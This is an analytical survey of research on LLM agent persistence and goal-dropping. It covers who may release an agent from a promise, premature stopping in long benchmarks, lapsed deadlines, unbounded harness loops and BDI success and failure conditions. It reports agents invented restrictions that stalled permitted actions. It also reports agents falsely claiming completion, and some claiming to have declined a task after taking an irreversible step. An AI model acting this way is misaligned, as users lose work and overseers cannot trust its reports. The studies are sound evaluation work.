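### When nobody tells the agent

A benchmark can easily send a message that changes the task, but it is harder to test what agents do when a goal becomes pointless and the user says nothing. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with agents that watch for a suitable car, house or ticket after the user has gone quiet. The harness sends the agent updates, and the agent should contact the user when something fits and otherwise stay silent. The agent may mark the task as completed only when the user confirms that her needs are met, and as failed only when she turns the offer down or cancels.

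Under this rule, the agent never drops the goal just because the user is silent. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 98.15% of the simple cases correctly but only 72.22% of the 54 harder ones, in which the user changed her requirements after the agent's first find. A Qwen3-32B model that the researchers trained for the purpose reached 85.19% on the harder cases. The rule prevents the agent from deciding on its own that the user has lost interest, but a user who has bought a car elsewhere and forgotten to mention it will keep receiving offers. An occasional message asking whether she is still looking would solve this with little trouble.

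Events can also remove the reason for a single step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, describes agents that try to rebook a flight and cancel the existing ticket before discovering that there is no suitable alternative. Cancelling made sense only if another flight was available, so that availability is the q for the cancellation in Cohen and Levesque's terms, and the agent could have checked it first. The study also found that some agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have declined the task. Checking that the reason still holds is much more important before an irreversible step than before another search.

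### Who may release an agent from a task

So far only one person has given the instructions. Suppose the agent works in a team channel, and the user's colleague writes, "Don't bother with the room." The colleague may know that the workshop is off, or may prefer a different venue.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rank doesn't determine who can release an agent from a promise. If an agent has promised Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, Alice is the creditor, the person to whom the agent owes the action. Only Alice, someone she has named to decide for her, or someone authorised by the organisation's policy can release the agent. The paper calls this power standing. Alice's manager doesn't have it by default, but a junior colleague does if Alice has handed the decision to them. The idea comes partly from later work by Singh,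 which gave the power of release to the creditor or to the wider setting that governs the commitment.

The standing rule is stricter than the classical relevance condition, which lets an agent stop if it believes a colleague's report that Alice no longer needs the room. Under the standing rule, the report is only evidence about what Alice wants, and the agent should ask her. Asking seems right when she is easy to reach, because people misreport one another and one message settles the question. However, anyone may report that the room is closed on Friday, because that claim concerns whether the task is possible, and the agent should check it.

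To test this, the researchers wrote 1,440 short workplace conversations. In each, the agent promises to do something when a condition is met, someone may try to cancel the promise, and the condition is met one or twenty steps later. The message could come from Alice, her delegate, a colleague, her manager or a bot, and it could be a direct cancellation, a hint, a second-hand report or a factual claim. In some conversations, a colleague told the agent to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. Half the conversations included a policy stating who may cancel.

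The table gives results on the 1,080 test conversations as percentages, first without the policy and then with it. The column on people without standing includes managers only in the second figure, because without the policy there is no rule on whether a manager may cancel.

| Model | Dropped the task though nobody cancelled | Carried it out after a valid release | Dropped it for someone without standing, without asking | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead" after the creditor cancelled |
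|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 94 / 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 100 / 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 67 / 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 72 / 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 / 28 | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 72 / 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 8 / 0 |

Agents dropped some of the tasks because they forgot them. Llama-3.1-8B dropped about as many tasks when nobody had cancelled anything, so its 61% is weak evidence about whom it obeys. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% all comes from one flawed kind of request, which asked the agent to post an announcement but didn't include the text.

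The results for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma are clear evidence of over-persistence, because here the right person withdrew the whole task. After the creditor cancelled the task directly, Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs without the policy. In one conversation it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," but booked the room a few turns later, when a bot's announcement that the agenda was final set off the old plan.

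Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never made that mistake, but without the policy they dropped the task after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. The policy largely prevented this. It did little to reduce the smaller models' persistence, and GPT-6 Luna carried out released tasks more often with it. Letting Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma reason before each reply made them behave more like the larger models. Without the policy, they carried out fewer released tasks but more often obeyed people who had no authority over the task.

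To find out what information the agents lacked, the researchers reminded them at every turn that they owed the task to Alice. This made them less likely to drop the task for somebody else. But Gemma then carried out 74% of the tasks Alice had released it from, up from 53%, because the reminder still listed them as open. When the reminder also recorded the release, the figure fell to 32%. GPT-6 Luna went from 37% to 3% in the same comparison.

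Real harnesses don't have a perfect record of promises, so five of the models were also tested with a ledger they kept themselves and updated after each message. Without the policy, keeping a ledger nearly stopped Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma and GPT-6 Luna from carrying out tasks they had been released from. But in 42–85% of runs, all five models recorded a cancellation as valid when it came from someone without standing to cancel, and most of them acted on those entries. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of the conversations correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four improved by 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error. The conversations were scripted and only the creditor answered questions, so the rates in a real team could be quite different.

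### Remarks that withdraw nothing

An agent that watches closely for cancellations may mistake another remark for one. If the user writes, "I'm not sure everyone can make it on Tuesday," she is unsure about attendance but still wants the room. Neither doubt about q nor a guess that she is about to cancel is grounds for dropping the goal. The agent can keep searching and ask her before it books.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes several errors of this type in agents that serve a single user. In one, the user makes a request that depends on an unsettled condition, and the agent abandons the whole request when it could have checked the condition. For example, if the user wrote, "If the big room in building three is free, take that one," the agent would drop the booking without looking up the room. In another,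 the user mentions several wishes one at a time, and the agent wrongly infers that they are incompatible and refuses a request it could have met. An agent may also treat silence as withdrawal. When the user raises several items but confirms only one, the agent irreversibly completes that one and leaves the others unresolved, without asking whether the user still wants them.

Hints are harder to handle because whether they release the agent depends on who gives them. Wei and colleagues count "looks like we won't need a room after all" as a release if it comes from Alice, the creditor, but not if it comes from a colleague. Without the policy, Gemma dropped the task after only 11% of the creditor's hints, while Qwen3.8-27B correctly carried it out after only 28% of a colleague's. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the task after every hint from the creditor and 22% of those from a colleague, and it asked the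 creditor what she wanted in 92% of the colleague's cases. It was much less careful with hints from her manager, dropping the task in 86% of those runs.

An agent that misreads a remark does less damage if it reports what it did, because the person who asked for the task (the creditor) can then correct the mistake. When a delegate cancelled a task and no policy required the agent to report it, every model told the creditor in fewer than a fifth of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. With the policy, GPT-6.1 Sol told the creditor in 88% of runs.

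## Stopping before the work is done

An agent may also stop when nobody has cancelled the task, every tool works and most of the budget is left. The workshop agent did this when it checked one building out of five and reported that no room was free. To measure how often agents quit like this, a tester needs long tasks that are known to be achievable, because an agent is right to give up on an impossible task.

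### Long tasks with a known solution

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) generates such tasks automatically. The tasks simulate seven kinds of business work, including logistics, factory production and the upkeep of technical documents. Each task consists of modules, such as publishing one page, and many modules need the output of earlier ones. An agent can't properly publish a page, for instance, without the current versions of the pages it depends on. The generator lengthens a task by adding modules and linking them to existing ones. Some tasks also change partway through, and the agent then has to redo whatever the change made invalid.

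A rule-based program first solves every task through the same public tools. This proves that the task is achievable, and the program's solution also sets the task's size and the number of tool calls the agent may make. The size is the number of tokens in the program's calls and their results. It runs from at most 64K (about 65,000) in the smallest group of tasks to between 512K and 1M in the largest. The allowance is:

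```
B  =  R + ⌈0.5 · A⌉
```

R is the number of calls the program made, and A is the number of those that carried out business operations. If the program made 1,000 calls, 600 of them for business operations, the agent may make 1,300. This leaves some room for mistakes. Each model's median successful run used only 8–12% more calls than the program.

An agent ends its run by submitting a final answer. The agent's instructions are that submitting ends the whole task and is not for reporting progress, and that if work is left, it must state what is unfinished and why it is stopping. The harness then requests confirmation and ends the run only if the agent submits again. These precautions make it unlikely that a question or progress update will end the run, as happens in some harnesses that stop on any reply without a tool call.

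Liu and colleagues count a failed final answer as an early stop if the agent had met less than 25% of the task's individual goals and had more than 50% of its allowance left. By the formula, such an agent has made fewer than about three-quarters of the calls the program needed. The table covers runs that failed after a final answer. The second column gives the share of these runs that were early stops across all five models, and the other columns give medians for two of the models.

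| Task size | Early stops, all models (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash: goals met (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash: allowance left (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: goals met (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: allowance left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 2.4 | 66.7 | 18.1 | 66.7 | 8.7 |
| 128K | 5.2 | 66.1 | 24.3 | 50.0 | 12.0 |
| 256K | 15.3 | 25.0 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 14.5 |
| 512K | 31.4 | 3.2 | 90.8 | 34.2 | 25.9 |
| 1M | 54.0 | 1.2 | 96.1 | 17.1 | 53.9 |

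Many more runs failed on the larger tasks, so the trend might partly reflect which runs the table includes. But the share of early stops among all runs, including successes, also rises, from 0.5% on the smallest tasks to 36.3% on the largest. The choice of cut-offs makes little difference. If a stop counts as early only when at least 60% of the allowance is left, early stops still account for 47.5% of failed answers on the largest tasks.

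Gemini 3.8 Flash is the most extreme case of stopping early. It completed 78.6% of the smallest tasks, so it could do this kind of work, but in its median failed run on the largest tasks it had barely begun when it stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of its 1,050 tasks, and in 746 of those it ended the run itself by giving a final answer. Not all of these stops were premature. On the smallest tasks, its median failed run had less than 9% of the allowance left, which may not have been enough to finish.

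GPT-5.6 Sol had much less excuse for stopping early in one run on a large task, where it had to complete 81 pages of documentation and could attempt 1,715 tool calls. After 172 attempts it had completed 11 pages, and it submitted a final answer. When the harness asked whether to end the entire task, it submitted again without attempting another tool call. At its rate so far, the other 70 pages would have taken about 1,100 of its 1,543 remaining attempts. Later pages might have been slower because they can depend on more earlier work, but the agent had plenty of attempts left to find out.

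### The same model in another harness

How readily GPT-5.6 Sol gives up seems to depend on the harness. Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, with the same reasoning setting and the same rule for the allowance. It completed 42 of them, compared with nine in the original harness, and failed final answers fell from 38 to eight.

The switch to Codex changed several things at once. In the original harness, the agent worked through an interface built around written procedures and supplied scripts, and the same rule determined when to summarise old history for every model. Codex let the model call the business operations directly and managed the history in its own way. The requests also reached the model by a different route. The comparison therefore can't show which change helped, but it does show that the failure rate depends on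 the harness as well as the model. Judging by the first result alone would have badly underestimated the model.

The rerun is weaker evidence about early stopping than the size of the improvement suggests. In the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol met between 86% and 94% of the individual goals in finance tasks of every size. It mostly fell short of the full requirements, which also include reviewing and publishing the final release. On the largest documentation tasks, it met only 41% of the goals. The researchers didn't run those tasks in Codex, so we don't know whether a different harness would have kept the agent going after page 11.

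The original harness cannot explain every early stop either. Grok 4.6 also used it, and met 73.4% of the goals on the largest tasks. In one successful logistics run, Grok arranged all 256 bookings in 3,571 attempts, 170 of which ended in errors. The harness evidently let an agent continue for a very long time, though it may have suited some models better than others.

### Leaving early and running out of time

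In SkillHorizon, 2,826 runs failed. The agent ended 2,558 of them with a final answer, and only 169 failed by exhausting the allowance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, found nearly the opposite. They gave 17 models 46 tasks to do on a computer's command line, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a program that analyses climate data. Of the 660 failed runs whose endings they classified, 518 reached the time limit of 90 minutes, 124 ended because the agent stopped, and the rest ended in harness errors. (The scores imply 732 failed runs, so the classification is incomplete.)

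The two results are compatible because the budgets differ. SkillHorizon's budget grows with the task, while Li and colleagues stopped every run after about the same length of time. Under a tight limit, an agent that would have quit in the second hour is cut off before then and recorded as a time-out. The share of voluntary stops therefore can't be compared between tests with different budgets, and a low share doesn't prove that agents persist well.

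Li and colleagues score each task from 0 to 1, which shows how far an agent had got when it stopped, and count a task as solved at 0.95. In runs that the agent ended itself, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 and Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. In 14 runs the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes and attribute them to the agent wrongly judging the task complete.

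That explanation is plausible, but the score isn't enough to confirm it, because an agent that scores 0.9 may know about the remaining defect and one that scores 0.1 may think it has finished. Half of the 14 cases come from a single task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters. Seven different models stopped there with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. Since so many models stopped at nearly the same point, something in the task may have made it look complete. The grading relies on hidden tests, and in many tasks the visible tests cover only simple examples, so passing them gives an agent some reason, but not enough, to think it is done.

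The best model in that study, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the second version, reports 48.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't measure progress since the first version, because the researchers added 31 tasks, repaired faulty ones and doubled the time limit to three hours.

In the new version, an agent can no longer end a failed run by declaring it complete. The harness tests each claim and lets the run continue if the work fails, so the new version doesn't divide failures into voluntary stops and time-outs. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also among the quickest to claim success, with median times to first claim of 7 and 8 minutes. On tasks they never solved, they claimed completion an average of 24 and 17 times. Four other models, including Grok 4.6, often waited 1.5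 to 2.5 hours before their first claim.

Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. A single such run can produce dozens of claims, so this figure isn't the rate at which agents are wrong when they first say they have finished. After its first rejection, an agent may also learn that a false claim carries no penalty and start using claims to test its work. The first claim is therefore better evidence of what the agent believes. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 24 minutes, which suggests that its claims after 7 minutes were often premature.

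GPT-5.6 Sol came second of fifteen models here and last of five in SkillHorizon. The tasks differ, and reasoning was set very high here but medium in SkillHorizon. Still, one would expect this contrast from a capable model that stops too readily, because the harness here sends it back to work when it tries to stop, while SkillHorizon's lets it stop.

### What the agent believed when it stopped

Under Cohen and Levesque's persistence clause, an agent may not drop a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or can never be achieved. This condition distinguishes stops that look alike in these statistics. Suppose the workshop agent stops with four buildings unchecked and no room booked, and its last message is sincere.

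| Last message | What the agent believes | Does stopping break the clause? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have booked a room." | The goal is achieved | No | The belief is false |
| "There is no free room in any building." | The goal can never be achieved | No | The belief is false |
| "I have checked one building. Four are left." | Neither | Yes | The agent wasn't committed to the goal |

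The clause allows an agent to stop because of a false belief, as the first two did, so only the third stop breaks it. Better tests or clearer tool results could correct those false beliefs, but they would do little for the third agent, which already knows the work is unfinished. If its goal were relativized, the third agent could also stop because it believed the user no longer wanted the room, but nothing in its message suggests it believed that.

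The strongest evidence is for agents stopping because they wrongly believe they have finished, since agents in the second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench explicitly claim to have done so. Agents also wrongly conclude that a task is impossible, as the office agent did when it told its user to send a presentation manually. It is harder to say how often agents stop without any grounds. SkillHorizon's prompt makes agents explain why they are leaving work undone, which is the evidence needed, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often agents gave each reason.

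The run that ended after 11 of 81 pages is a good candidate for stopping without a ground. The agent is unlikely to have believed that all 81 pages were finished, unless it had badly lost track. It may have thought that it couldn't complete the rest within its allowance, although its pace suggested that it could. The number of pages and attempts isn't enough to tell whether it had a ground, but if its final answer listed the missing pages and named no obstacle, then it had none.

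A misunderstanding of the task can also look like a lack of commitment. If an agent takes "find me a room" to mean "look in the nearest building and report back", it will stop after one building and correctly believe that it has achieved the goal it adopted, even though the user had a different goal in mind. A tester needs to know what the agent took its goal to be before concluding that the agent abandoned it.

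### Goals that lapse

Some goals fail because the agent works on other things until a deadline passes, without ever deciding to stop. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Zhangs cited earlier) tested this with personal assistants that look after someone's insurance, work and housing for 60 simulated days. The assistant gets no list of tasks, so it has to notice problems in the daily events and records and deal with them in time. For example, an insurer reports that a premium is unpaid although the bank issued a receipt, and the assistant has to get the error corrected before the user loses her cover.

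The researchers ran six systems three times each on eight simulated households with 24 problems per household. The systems resolved between 23.6% and 61.6% of the problems. In 1,038 of the 2,096 failures, the agent had obtained all the key facts before the deadline.

The agents might have later lost those facts, since most of the systems began a new conversation every day and carried over only their notes, feedback and a list of things to watch. For five systems, the researchers had saved the model's inputs from two of the three runs. In 460 of the 1,295 failures in those runs (35.5%), the key facts were still in the last input the model received while it could have acted. Forgetting therefore can't explain those 460 failures, though the model may not have used the facts it was given.

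The problem is clearest in Grok, which made 289 timely and well-supported judgments that something was wrong but never took adequate action in 128 of those cases. In one of the 128, it found that a supplier had issued a credit while another record still showed the full charge. It noted the conflict and set a reminder to watch for changes. DeepSeek found the same two records, got confirmation and made the approved correction before the deadline.

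More activity didn't necessarily help. Qwen made 4,504 more tool calls than Fable in the same simulations but resolved two fewer problems (206 against 208). Almost 44% of the additional calls reported risks or set up something else to watch. A harness that tests for repetition or silence would classify an agent like this as active.

The persistence clause allows this behaviour. An agent can keep the goal of correcting the insurance record and watch the records every day without doing anything to fix it. Once the deadline has passed, the agent correctly believes that it can no longer correct the record in time, and must drop the goal. Creel's revised theory comes closer to ruling this out, because it assumes that a committed agent eventually forms a plan that it expects to work right away. But the agent may still form that plan after the deadline. A specification for a personal assistant also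 needs to include a time by which the agent must act.

In other cases the agent waited because of a false belief. After its request was turned down, one assistant saved a note that it had to wait for another record before trying again. The rejection had imposed no such condition, but the agent was still following the note days later. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute 18.9% of the failures they classified to restrictions that agents had invented, and 21.3% to agents that didn't take an available action or adjust one that wasn't working. Missing or unconnected information was the largest category, at 30.2%, and in a further 21.3% the records didn't show a specific cause.

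An invented restriction is like a false belief that the goal is impossible, except that it blocks only one way of reaching the goal, and only for the time being. Correcting it can help. When the researchers gave agents a note that wrongly forbade contacting someone and then corrected the note, the agents resumed permitted enquiries. Reminders to act helped less, because agents sometimes restarted a task and then missed the deadline for its later steps.

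Smaller goals can also lapse within a single run. In SkillHorizon, agents never rechecked some of the goals that had failed a test, and this share rose from 5.4% on the smallest tasks to 10.1% on the largest. Some of these goals were probably left over when the run ended, but an agent with hundreds of items to complete can also lose track of one while it continues with the rest.

### Possible causes

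Weak self-checking is the best-supported proposed cause, at least for agents that wrongly think they have finished. The many failed claims of completion in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 are direct evidence that agents declare success without adequate checks. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis for scientific work in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They took 100 research problems, mostly from recent papers, withheld the published results and had agents carry out each study from first idea to written report. In the last stage, the agent had to review its own report before submitting it.

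A second agent then compared each of the 800 reports with the code, data and logs behind it. The comparison can catch an agent that claims a result its code didn't produce or describes a method it never ran. A user who reads such a report will think the study is complete when part of the work is missing. The researchers conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check their output against their findings, revise it and question how they reached it. Telling an agent to review its work evidently doesn't guarantee that it will find what is missing.

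They attribute this weakness to the models because the same failures recur in all eight combinations of model and harness. The design gives only limited support for that, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a harness of their own. The study therefore can't show how much a different harness would have helped, and the researchers say they leave this question open. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in Codex are a good reason not to assume it would have helped very little. Poor self-checking also can't explain why an agent stops when it knows that work remains.

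Long histories have also been proposed as a cause of early stops, but when an agent stops near the start of a large task, the amount of work left seems a likelier explanation. Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrap up its work as it approached the limit on its history. Early stops also become more common as tasks grow, but a large task produces a long history only if the agent keeps working on it. In its failed runs on the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically left 96.1% of its allowance unused. With the documentation task's allowance of 1,715 attempts, that would mean stopping after about 67.

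The run that ended after 11 pages supports this. SkillHorizon's harness starts to summarise the history at an estimated 200,000 tokens, less than half of what the models could take in. The agent stopped before that point, so it hadn't lost any instructions to a summary and wasn't close to the models' input limit. Agents whose history was summarised met more goals, 71.3% against 37.0% in comparable groups of runs. Liu and colleagues rightly don't credit the summaries for the difference, because an agent that quits early never has enough history to summarise.

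Losing details from the history caused some extra work. When a summary had removed details the agent needed for a step, 77.2% of first attempts at that step passed, compared with 84.5% when the details were still in view. After further attempts, the gap shrank to two percentage points. Missing history can therefore make an agent less accurate, but this comparison doesn't show that it makes the agent give up.

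Agents may also stop early because they don't know how much effort the user expects. Someone who asks an agent to find a room may want a quick look or an exhaustive search, and the agent can reasonably be unsure which. This explanation is weaker for SkillHorizon because a sample documentation task calls for every requested page, the agent can see its allowance, and the harness prompts it to confirm before it ends the run. But the instructions explicitly allow incomplete submissions, and some models may take that as permission to do less. Researchers could test whether unclear expectations cause early stopping by running the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that the user expects all of the work. None of these five studies includes that comparison.

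The most speculative explanation is that models learn to stop early from training on short exchanges. Many chatbot exchanges end after one helpful reply, so a model trained largely on them might treat a tidy summary as the natural end of any task, even with 70 pages left. That would fit the runs in which agents stop after a modest amount of good work. But the studies compare finished models whose training differs in many unknown ways, so the fact that Grok 4.6 works longer before stopping is not evidence for this cause in particular. A better test would train copies of one model on tasks of different lengths and then compare how much of a long task each completes before it stops.

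## Building stopping conditions into the program around the model

Most people who build agents can't retrain the model, but they can change the harness. A harness can end a run that has become pointless, or keep one going while work remains. Some harnesses can't even end a pointless run, because a loop in their own code has no dependable way to stop.

### Loops without an exit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches agents' source code for "infinite agentic loops" without running the agents. Such a loop leads from a model or tool call back to the same call, costs money or lengthens the history on each pass, and has no firm limit.

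IAL-Scan first reads a project's Python files and lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, limits and exits. This list alone would miss many cycles, because developers who use a framework often don't write the loop themselves. They register a tool in one place and declare in another that its results go back to the model, and the framework repeats the cycle. The researchers therefore gave IAL-Scan a description of how eight frameworks connect these pieces. IAL-Scan joins everything into a graph, finds the groups of points from which execution can return to where it started, and keeps the groups that an agent can reach and that trigger costly work.

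Finally, IAL-Scan checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count either. If an agent may take ten turns per attempt, but an outer loop starts a new attempt whenever an evaluator rejects the result, the number of attempts is still unlimited.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 filtered out most of them as harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. In the other six reports, the loop had a limit that was hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

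Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share could be higher because the researchers looked for missed loops only in the 264 projects that had produced a candidate, where they found seven more. On the other hand, they confirmed loops by reading code, which shows that nothing guarantees a loop will end, but most runs of it may still end quickly in practice.

The most common pattern, with 17 of the 68 cases, is a retry without a limit. One example comes from LiteRAG, whose planner asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply, which means converting the text into a structure the program can use. In simplified form, the loop works like this:

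```
success = False
while not success:
    ask the model for a plan
    try to parse the reply
        if it parses:         success = True
        if it doesn't:        ignore the error
    if the plan is rejected:  success = False
```

Suppose the model puts a friendly sentence before the plan and the parser can't handle it. The program ignores the error and requests another reply. The second reply will often be fine, so a developer could use this code for a long time without noticing the problem. But if the model can't produce an acceptable plan for some request, the loop keeps requesting replies, and the developer keeps paying for them, until somebody kills the program.

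A limit of five attempts would end the loop. The program would then have to handle the failure, but the code discards the parser's error, which a developer would want to see first.

An assistant published by NVIDIA also retries without a limit, but in a better way. When the model's reply is empty, the program adds a message asking for a real output before trying again, which gives the next attempt some chance of going differently. The history grows with each attempt.

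### What loop guards catch and miss

The simplest guard is a limit on steps. If it covers the whole loop, the run will end whatever the model does. But the limit doesn't depend on the task, so it can stop a slow agent one turn before the agent would have found a room, and it lets an agent that has no chance of succeeding use all forty turns.

A harness can end some hopeless runs earlier by looking for repeated actions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an action as repetitive if the agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns, and reports this in 12.4% of one model's samples. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, note that OpenHands waits until the same call has returned the same result four times in a row. Their own rule has no such threshold and covers the whole run:

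```
x_t  =  (a_t, o_t)
s_t  =  1   if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i
        0   otherwise
```

Here a_t is the tool call at step t, ignoring differences in formatting, and o_t is its result. Step t is a repeat if s_t is 1, and a run "loops" if it contains at least one repeat. By this rule, an agent that alternates between two files is looping as soon as it returns to the first and finds it unchanged. A rule that compares only consecutive calls would miss this. The repeat rule can also flag an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished, even though it is right to keep checking.

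Blocking repeated calls also has limited benefits. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls, with a harness that summarised the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens. The agent looped in 57.3% of runs. A guard against exact repeats lowered this to 46.7%, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.3%. A guard that refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result can save tool calls, but it didn't make the agent less likely to propose repeats. The agent still proposed calls it had already made in about 70% of tasks, as often as without the guard.

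A summary can add to the problem by deleting the record of what the agent has done. When the researchers removed the latest call and its result from the history, the agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when they left it in. Even with its whole history available, the agent looped in 29.0% of runs.

Training worked better. The DeLoop method takes a repeated call from one of the agent's own runs, finds the first later action that was different and not itself a repeat, and trains the model to prefer that action. This cut looping to 6.1% of runs and the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but only 25.9% of runs succeeded. The lower loop rate could mean that the model learned to choose better actions, but the training may also partly have taught it to give up sooner, since an agent that stops after five steps has little chance to repeat itself. The results for the larger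 Qwen3-32B are more encouraging, because its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

A test for lack of progress doesn't have to look for exact repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* also compares the agent's consecutive pieces of reasoning and flags them when their wording overlaps by more than 75%. One flagged agent wrote "I am giving up" at turn 71 and repeated it in an identical turn, still inside the loop. The detector was right that the agent was making no progress, but the agent had apparently decided to stop and kept running because nothing in the harness acted on that decision.

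Measuring progress on the task itself usually takes another model. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to read a finished run and list the steps at which the agent was in an error loop or had made no meaningful progress for several steps. If the agent never got stuck, the prompt supplies the summary "Agent completed task successfully". This is a mistake because an agent can quit early without getting stuck, as the workshop agent did when it stopped after one building.

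A step limit would end one of the three faulty workshop runs at turn forty, and the other guards would probably do nothing. The guards check how the agent is working, but these runs went wrong because of what had happened to the goal.

### Success and failure conditions in agent languages

Programmers dealt with this problem before language models existed. In languages for agents based on beliefs, desires and intentions, a program consists mainly of plans, each with a triggering event and a condition under which it applies. In AgentSpeak, one of the best known of these languages, a goal is little more than a trigger for plans. If the agent can't take the next step of a plan, it may drop the whole intention, even if the obstacle is temporary or another plan would work.

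A later language, CAN, gave goals an explicit form:

```
Goal(φs, P, φf)
```

*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) defines how CANPLAN2, a revised agent programming language, runs a goal that has a procedure P for pursuing it, a success condition φs and a failure condition φf. The agent adopts the goal only if it believes neither condition holds and it has a relevant plan. If the agent comes to believe φs, the goal succeeds, even if P is unfinished or somebody else brought φs about. If it comes to believe φf, the goal fails at once. If P finishes and the agent believes neither condition holds, it goes back to its full set of plans and tries again.

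The last rule, that reaching the end of the procedure doesn't count as success, is the most useful one for language-model agents. A harness that ends the run when the model calls a "finish" tool treats reaching the end as success.

Sardina and Padgham use a thirsty agent to show how commitment to a means can go wrong. The agent goes to buy a can of soda, finds it sold out, and sees bottles of water on the shelf. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while an agent in the original CAN may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. In CANPLAN2, the agent drops a blocked subgoal when it has another way to reach the goal above it, so it buys the water. If it has no alternative, it keeps the subgoal and waits, since dropping it would gain nothing.

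The failure condition can cover more than impossibility. One of their examples is a cleaning robot:

```
RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy   →   Goal(¬RoomDirty, clean, HasWork)
```

An idle robot that believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal of a clean room. The goal fails if the robot gets work to do, even though having work doesn't make cleaning impossible. Sardina and Padgham intend the failure condition φf to cover both goals that are impossible and goals that are no longer required, which Cohen and Levesque treat as separate grounds for dropping a goal.

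The interpreter, the program that executes the language, runs the agent in a fixed cycle. It first selects one intention and carries out a single step of it. It then takes in everything that has happened in the meantime, including new requests and sensor readings. Finally, it ends each active goal whose success or failure condition the agent now believes is true. Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no achieved or failed goals among its active ones, it will have none at the end of any cycle.

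The proof works because the interpreter makes the check, so the author of a plan can't forget it and the agent can't skip it. Language-model agents have no such step between recognising that a goal is finished and acting on it. The interpreter also takes in new information before each step. If the user cancels while the agent is listing rooms in the third building, the interpreter ends the goal before the next step, which might have been the booking.

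The guarantee covers only what the agent believes, and a programmer has to write the conditions by hand. Sardina and Padgham also concede that an agent may over-commit to a goal if it always has a plan it can carry out but the plans never achieve anything. The workshop agent without a booking tool is an example, because it can always list another building. The language also has no way to set a goal aside for later.

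### A task record for the workshop

In this notation, the workshop agent's goal might be Goal(room booked, find and book a room, tool gone ∨ workshop cancelled). The agent would correctly stop on either event, but the goal would fail in the same way both times, even though the user needs to be told different things. A more detailed record could list each reason for stopping separately, along with what to do about it. The following record is an invented, untested example.

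```
Goal              The user has a room for 20 people on Tuesday.
Achieved if       the booking tool has confirmed a room with at least 20 seats
                  for Tuesday, or the user says she has a room.
Impossible if     (a) the booking tool is no longer in the list of tools, or
                  (b) the agent has listed all five buildings and no room fits.
Reason            The user still wants the room.
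Cancelled by      a message that withdraws the request.
Who may release   the user, or someone she has named.
```

When achieved     Report the room number. End.
When impossible   (a) Send the user the free rooms and ask her to book one. Suspend.
                  (b) Report that all five buildings are full. End.
When cancelled    Book nothing. Report any booking already made. End.
When in doubt     Ask the user. Keep searching, but don't book until she answers.
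When out of turns Report which buildings are left. Suspend.
```

The harness keeps the record and compares it with the state of the run before each action and whenever the model tries to finish. It can check much of the record without a model, because it can look up which tools exist, which buildings the agent has listed, what the booking tool returned and who sent each message. It needs a model to decide whether a message withdraws the request.

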